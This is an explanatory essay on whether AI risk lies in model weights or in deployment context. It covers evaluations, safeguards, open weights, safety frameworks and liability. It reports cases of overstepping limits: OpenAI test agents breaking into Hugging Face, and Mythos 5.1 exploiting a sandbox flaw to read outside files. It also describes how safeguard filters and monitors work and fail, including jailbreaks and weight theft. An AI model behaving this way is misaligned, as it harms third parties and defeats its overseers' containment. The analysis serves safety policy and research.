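Their exceptions are outputs that are objectionable whatever anyone does with them, such as child sexual abuse material or copyrighted text that the model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all intimate images, and many do, because users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

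The phishing example shows that a model often can't distinguish harmful uses of a capability from harmless ones, but which capabilities the model has still matters. A model that can't write a coherent email can't help a phisher in any context, and a developer can establish that without knowing who the users are. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for capabilities that are too useful to leave out.

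The argument may also weaken as models carry out more of an attack. Someone who asks a model for one email can hide the malicious web page from it, but someone who has an agent build the page, write the email and take over the victim's account has to reveal much more. An attacker could still divide the work among several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to check whether models can automate such a chain of steps, to give defenders early warning.

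Another response is to give the system more context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same observation, that a request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. It proposes giving answers that could serve either purpose only to users whose identity the company has verified. The paper offers an untested conceptual framework, and verification wouldn't stop a trusted user from misusing an answer. But verification would let a company answer a hospital's security team and refuse the same request from a stranger, without changing the model's weights.

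O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where the model is used. He thinks the best place to act should be judged case by case, and that blanket statements ruling out either level are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor deny that testing and aligning models is useless. They mostly discuss what determines whether a model is safe, while O'Keefe mostly discusses where to intervene. Engineers have long treated physical safety as a property of whole systems, and *On the Meaning of AI Safety* applies this view to AI. But safety can depend on the whole system even when changing the weights is the most effective remedy, just as redesigning one part can be the best way to make an aircraft safer.

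### What tests of a model alone can show

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give a more formal version of the argument from context. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (in which they include prompts and the user interface as well as tools and memory), and C is the deployment context, including the users, the task and the human oversight. A test of M alone can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

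They illustrate this with two hypothetical medical systems that use the same weights. A doctor asks both about an interaction between two drugs. The first passes the question straight to the model and returns its answer. The second has the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system handles missing information better, but no test of the weights alone could distinguish the two.

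Vishwarupe and colleagues then examined what existing tests measure. Two trained coders rated how fully 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, cover eight aspects of how a model works with its users. None scored whether the model helps users check its answers, and only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model reaches those answers. A model could therefore do well on all 16 and still leave its users unable to spot mistakes.

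They also ran three models in four kinds of scaffolding and had coders rate the 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffolding was used. One kind explicitly told the model to help users verify its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.33 with each of the four kinds. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave the most help with no special scaffolding.

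With only 15 transcripts for each combination, the test could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. The large difference between the models still limits what either side of the dispute can claim, because neither the weights nor the scaffolding alone would have been enough to predict how much help Claude would give.

The study measured helpfulness to users, and a developer worried about a dangerous capability usually has a different question. It wants to know the worst that the model could do in any deployment it expects:

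worst case = maximum of harm(f(M, S, C)) over the expected S and C

If skilled testers using the best available scaffolding can't get a model to write working attacks, that is evidence that many deployments of the model can't be used to write them either, although the testers may have missed abilities the model has. If the testers succeed, some deployments could be dangerous, but the test doesn't show how dangerous a particular one is. Testing can therefore support a claim of safety more easily for a weak model than for a strong one.

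Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that only tests of models are cheap and standard enough to compare products from different companies. They agree that comparison matters, and propose testing every model in the same few kinds of scaffolding and reporting the configuration with each result. They answer the objection that companies already monitor their products in use by arguing that figures such as clicks and returning customers measure whether a product serves the company, which may not be the same as serving its users.

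### One model released under two names

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, announced in September 2026, have identical weights, so comparing them comes close to a direct test of the last step of the argument. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, which reads the network's internal activity, screens all traffic for anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the traffic the probe flags, and the system blocks the exchange or allows it based on both results. If the exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable on most interfaces. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for the earlier Fable 5, and estimated in *Claude Fable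 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that those safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic found that the safeguards for Fable 5.1 triggered consistently in all its tests of cyber capability, and concluded that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in Firefox 147. Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 131.

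If the weights alone determined the risk, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public would be as dangerous as releasing Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Fable needs strong safeguards only because of the capabilities it learned in training, but the remaining risk also depends on how well those safeguards work.

A model's capabilities still matter when it has safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Anthropic calls jailbreaking its safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible, and an attacker who succeeded would gain far more from Mythos than from a weak model. Someone who stole the weights could also run them without the filters, so the security of Anthropic's own computers is one of the most important protections for the public version.

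Safeguards also block legitimate work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer. The blog post attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It also reports that all the successful attacks in Anthropic's own tests were on the fallback model. If so, a safeguard against one danger can expose users to another by switching them to a less robust model.

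The Firefox result also shows that the risk depends on the target. Anthropic had removed several of the browser's defences, including the process sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in version 148, so these attacks would not have worked on an up-to-date browser. In another test, Mythos 5.1 had to find and exploit flaws in fully patched open-source programs. Across roughly 830 entry points, it got the highest score, for taking control of what a program does next, on 17 targets. Installing updates quickly protects people from known flaws but not from flaws that a model finds first.

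### When anyone can download the weights

Anthropic can change the safeguards on Fable because people use the model through computers that Anthropic controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Each person who downloads them chooses the prompt, the tools and the filters, and can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The developer has no reliable way to see what people ask, cut off a user or withdraw the model.

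This makes the developer's earlier decisions much more important. Before publication, the developer can choose the training data, train the model to refuse, test what a determined user could get from it, and decide whether to publish. After publication, nobody can reliably add a safeguard to every copy. For published weights, then, the last step of the argument is nearly right about who among those handling the model can prevent harm. It is nearly right because publication removes most later opportunities to control the model, not because the capability came from training, which is also true of Mythos.

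A developer that publishes weights therefore has to leave a larger margin for error than one that hosts its model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that new attack methods can require stronger safeguards even if a model's capabilities stay the same.

Email companies can still protect targets by blocking links to known phishing sites, whichever model wrote the message, and software companies can fix flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that published and unpublished models may not differ greatly in safety. They do recognise one advantage of keeping a model behind a company's website, which is that the company can monitor accounts. An investigator who sees hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps the attack that followed, has much more evidence than a filter that judges one request at a time.

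They recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. In 2024, they and other researchers used this approach and judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, but substantial risk in producing intimate images without consent. The judgement about software flaws concerned much weaker models than Mythos 5.1, so that risk needs to be reassessed for models released now.

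Marginal comparisons can also hide a cumulative increase. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, and every developer considers that acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰), although no developer approved an increase of more than 10%. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

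### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer or outside deployer was involved. A developer can therefore cause harm with a model before releasing it.

The break-in happened during development in the sense of a period of time, since OpenAI was still testing. "Development" can also mean the process that sets the weights, and the timing of the break-in doesn't show that the risk came from that process alone. The agents also had a task, tools and a way to reach another company's computers. Those are part of the context, even though the developer supplied all of them. With the same weights but no route to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face.

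A model in testing is already in use, with the developer as its user. Testers often remove safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. This makes the test more informative but also more dangerous, because containment must then prevent harm that filters would prevent in a public product.

Containment can also fail on a smaller scale. While an outside organisation was testing Mythos 5.1, the model used a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. But the company has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

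Developers have responded by changing both the models and the systems around them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task, looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction, and can pause the work until a person has checked it. The training changes the models' weights, but the monitor would help even without that change.

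Rules that apply only when a product reaches the public would come too late for such incidents. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many policy proposals fail to deal with the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. According to Stelling and colleagues, a later California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks that must also cover models they use internally.

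### A capable model and an unsuccessful novice

A capability may also pose no risk because people can't turn it into results. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, who had either access to language models from mid-2025 or only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% succeeded on the trial's main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

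These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better, which would have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't have a very large effect for novices, but only weak evidence that they had none.

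On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.221. But answering a question about a procedure is different from getting a beginner to carry it out. Even if the model has the knowledge, the beginner may lack the practical skill to use it. They may contaminate a sample, misread a result, or fail to notice that something has gone wrong and so never ask the right question.

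Tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that people with expertise gain more from a model. Anthropic had biologists, chemists and non-specialists try to develop dangerous plans with a version that rarely refused. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors, while others kept them in their plans. Such a model could therefore increase the risk from trained people more than from novices.

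Neither source settles what a novice could do now. The trial used models more than a year old. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it bases that judgement on expert ratings, written plans and automated tests, not on tests of beginners working in a laboratory. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out whether the gap between knowledge and results has closed.

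An average can also be a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If a model helps one person in 10,000 and makes no difference to the rest, a trial with 153 people will almost certainly miss the effect. Such a small effect would hardly matter for an ordinary laboratory skill, but it might for a weapon that could kill thousands. The person helped would still need materials, equipment and the intention to do harm.

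### How laws and companies divide the matter

The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties for general-purpose models and others based on a system's intended use. A language model's developer can have duties because the model is widely capable, even if nobody has chosen a specific purpose for it. A company that turns the same model into a tool for screening job applicants takes on further duties because of that use.

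According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage those risks. The Code lists capabilities, propensities and contextual factors separately, so a developer can't satisfy it by assuming that a capable model is dangerous or that a well-behaved one is safe. But the developer has to assess contexts that other companies will create, often before it knows what those contexts will be.

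Companies' own frameworks usually combine the conditions in an "if-then" rule, which requires safeguards of a certain strength if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. Stelling and colleagues distinguish containment measures, which stop outsiders from stealing the weights and the model from copying itself to outside computers, from deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring. When neither is enough, a company needs positive evidence that the system is safe. It might argue that the model can't do the harm (capability), that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try (propensity).

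Such a rule works only if the company measures the model's capability with safeguards off. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for tests on versions of a model that rarely refuse. Anthropic likewise used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 for several of its biology tests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. It ran its cyber tests without the safeguards and assessed the safeguards separately. A low score on the finished product could mean that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards blocked it.

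Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has passed the threshold for helping people make known biological weapons, so it acts as if the model has. It relies on filters, restricted access, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, rapid responses to new ones, and security against theft of the weights, none of which change the weights themselves. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low but not negligible, even though it assumes the model has the dangerous capability.

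Outsiders can't easily check whether a company's rule is strict enough. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and companies have revised their frameworks since. The researchers also acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement.

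Two of the gaps they found concern dormant capabilities and harm before release. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on risks chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A capability that nobody thought to test for would not trigger any safeguards. Measures against loss of control over AI systems were also underdeveloped, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of protections they would apply.

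### Who should act

If training supplies dangerous capabilities and prompts only bring them out, responsibility for reducing the risk seems to fall mainly on the people who choose the training data and methods. They can filter out dangerous material or decide not to train a model at all. If the context supplies much of the capability, more of that responsibility seems to fall on the people who control access to the model, give it tools and deploy it.

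The origin of a capability doesn't determine who can best prevent the harm. A model's ability to write a convincing email comes mostly from training, but a developer can't remove it without ruining the product, whereas an email company can block the malicious link. Even if a user pastes in nearly all the information for a dangerous task and needs the model only to correct a few mistakes, the developer may be the only one able to notice, because it can monitor the conversation.

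Narayanan and Kapoor refer to a principle from the economics of law called the least cost avoider, under which the duty to prevent a harm falls on whoever can do so at the lowest cost. Who that is differs across the cases above. When a model's weights are published, much of the duty falls on the developer before release, because nobody can add safeguards to every copy later. When a model is available only through a company's website, the duty falls on whoever sets access and monitors accounts. In an evaluation, it falls on the team that connects the model to tools and networks, whether or not that team helped train it.

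The principle is harder to apply when several people could each prevent part of the harm. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 10% of the attacks that get past the filter, 1% get through. Removing either defence because the other is cheaper would let ten times as many attacks through. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches attacks the filter missed as reliably as it catches others, which may be false if one trick defeats both. Defences run by different people, such as a developer's filter and a hospital's software updates, are less likely to fail together.

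Knowing where a capability comes from helps show which remedies will work. If safety training has only suppressed a capability, the developer has to keep the weights secure or accept that others will bring it back. If filtering the training data has kept the knowledge out of the weights, theft of the weights matters less, but the people who control the missing documents, or the search tools that find them, also have to act. Filtering out a skill that defenders also need, such as finding software flaws, would harm the people it was meant to protect, so controlling access to the model matters more.

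The person best placed to prevent a harm may not be the one who should bear the burden of it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society, since everyone has to adapt to convincing fake images and better fraud. They think developers have a moral duty to take on some of this burden because they profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal means of enforcing that duty. As a first step, they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. That rule would apply to a company that runs someone else's published weights for its customers, but not to a person who runs them on a private computer.
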